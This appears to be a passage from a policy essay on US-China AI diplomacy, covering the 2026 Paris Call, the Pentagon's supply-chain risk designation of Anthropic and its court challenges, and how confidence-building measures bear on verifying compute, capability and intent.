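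The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 concerns civilian AI. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) lists as signatories six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The call could still slightly help a state that is behind in AI, because two of the leading American developers would report incidents to a group that includes foreign governments.

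### What the Pentagon would not accept

A domestic dispute shows how firmly the US government resists outside limits on military AI. Anthropic asked for assurances that the armed forces would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions, then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems.

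Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, the last day of Xi's visit to Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

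The refusal does not prove that the Pentagon plans to field weapons without human control. Since 2012, its policy has required commanders to keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, although senior officials can waive the review of new autonomous weapons in urgent cases. Less than two months after the appeals ruling, Bessent described an understanding with China that overlaps with one of Anthropic's two requests. The government seems willing to accept such a rule when it can write and change the rule itself, but not when someone else could enforce it.

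A rival gains little from a rule if whoever wrote it can change it in private. The court's reasoning also matters for the engineering proposals. If an American company's influence over a model counts as a security risk, the same government would find it far harder to accept a chip that a joint American and Chinese body could block, or a model whose refusals it could not remove.

China has no comparable test, because its companies cannot sue the armed forces over such a restriction and publish their arguments. Beijing can at least learn the American government's position from an open dispute like this, but Washington has no equivalent way to learn China's.

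### Which of the four claims these measures touch

None of the agreements covers the compute claim. Neither government has offered to declare its chips, and the American export rules of November are meant to deny chips to China.

Confidence-building measures would provide only limited evidence about how a state uses its AI. An accident alert would reveal that a certain kind of work was under way, but only after something had gone wrong and only if the owner chose to report it. Advance notice of large training runs, similar to notice of missile launches, would help more. Satellites and power records could show roughly whether a site was big enough for the announced run. An unannounced run would be harder to detect than an unannounced missile launch.

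The plan to exchange testing methods would help slightly in verifying claims about AI capabilities. If American and Chinese testers agreed on how to measure a model's skill at cyber-attack, each side would find the other's results easier to interpret. But the public accounts include no commitment by either government to test the other's models or hand over scores.

Most of the agreed language concerns the intent claim, but it does not cover the intention a lagging state fears most, a deliberate disarming strike. Rules on human control guard against a machine starting a war by itself. A leading state could follow all of them and still order such a strike, with an officer approving each step, and the president who gave the order would be the human whom the Shenzhen understanding requires. China would need something closer to the restraint that Patell and Guest propose to get a promise about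 what that human may decide, and none of the three meetings in 2026 produced one in public.
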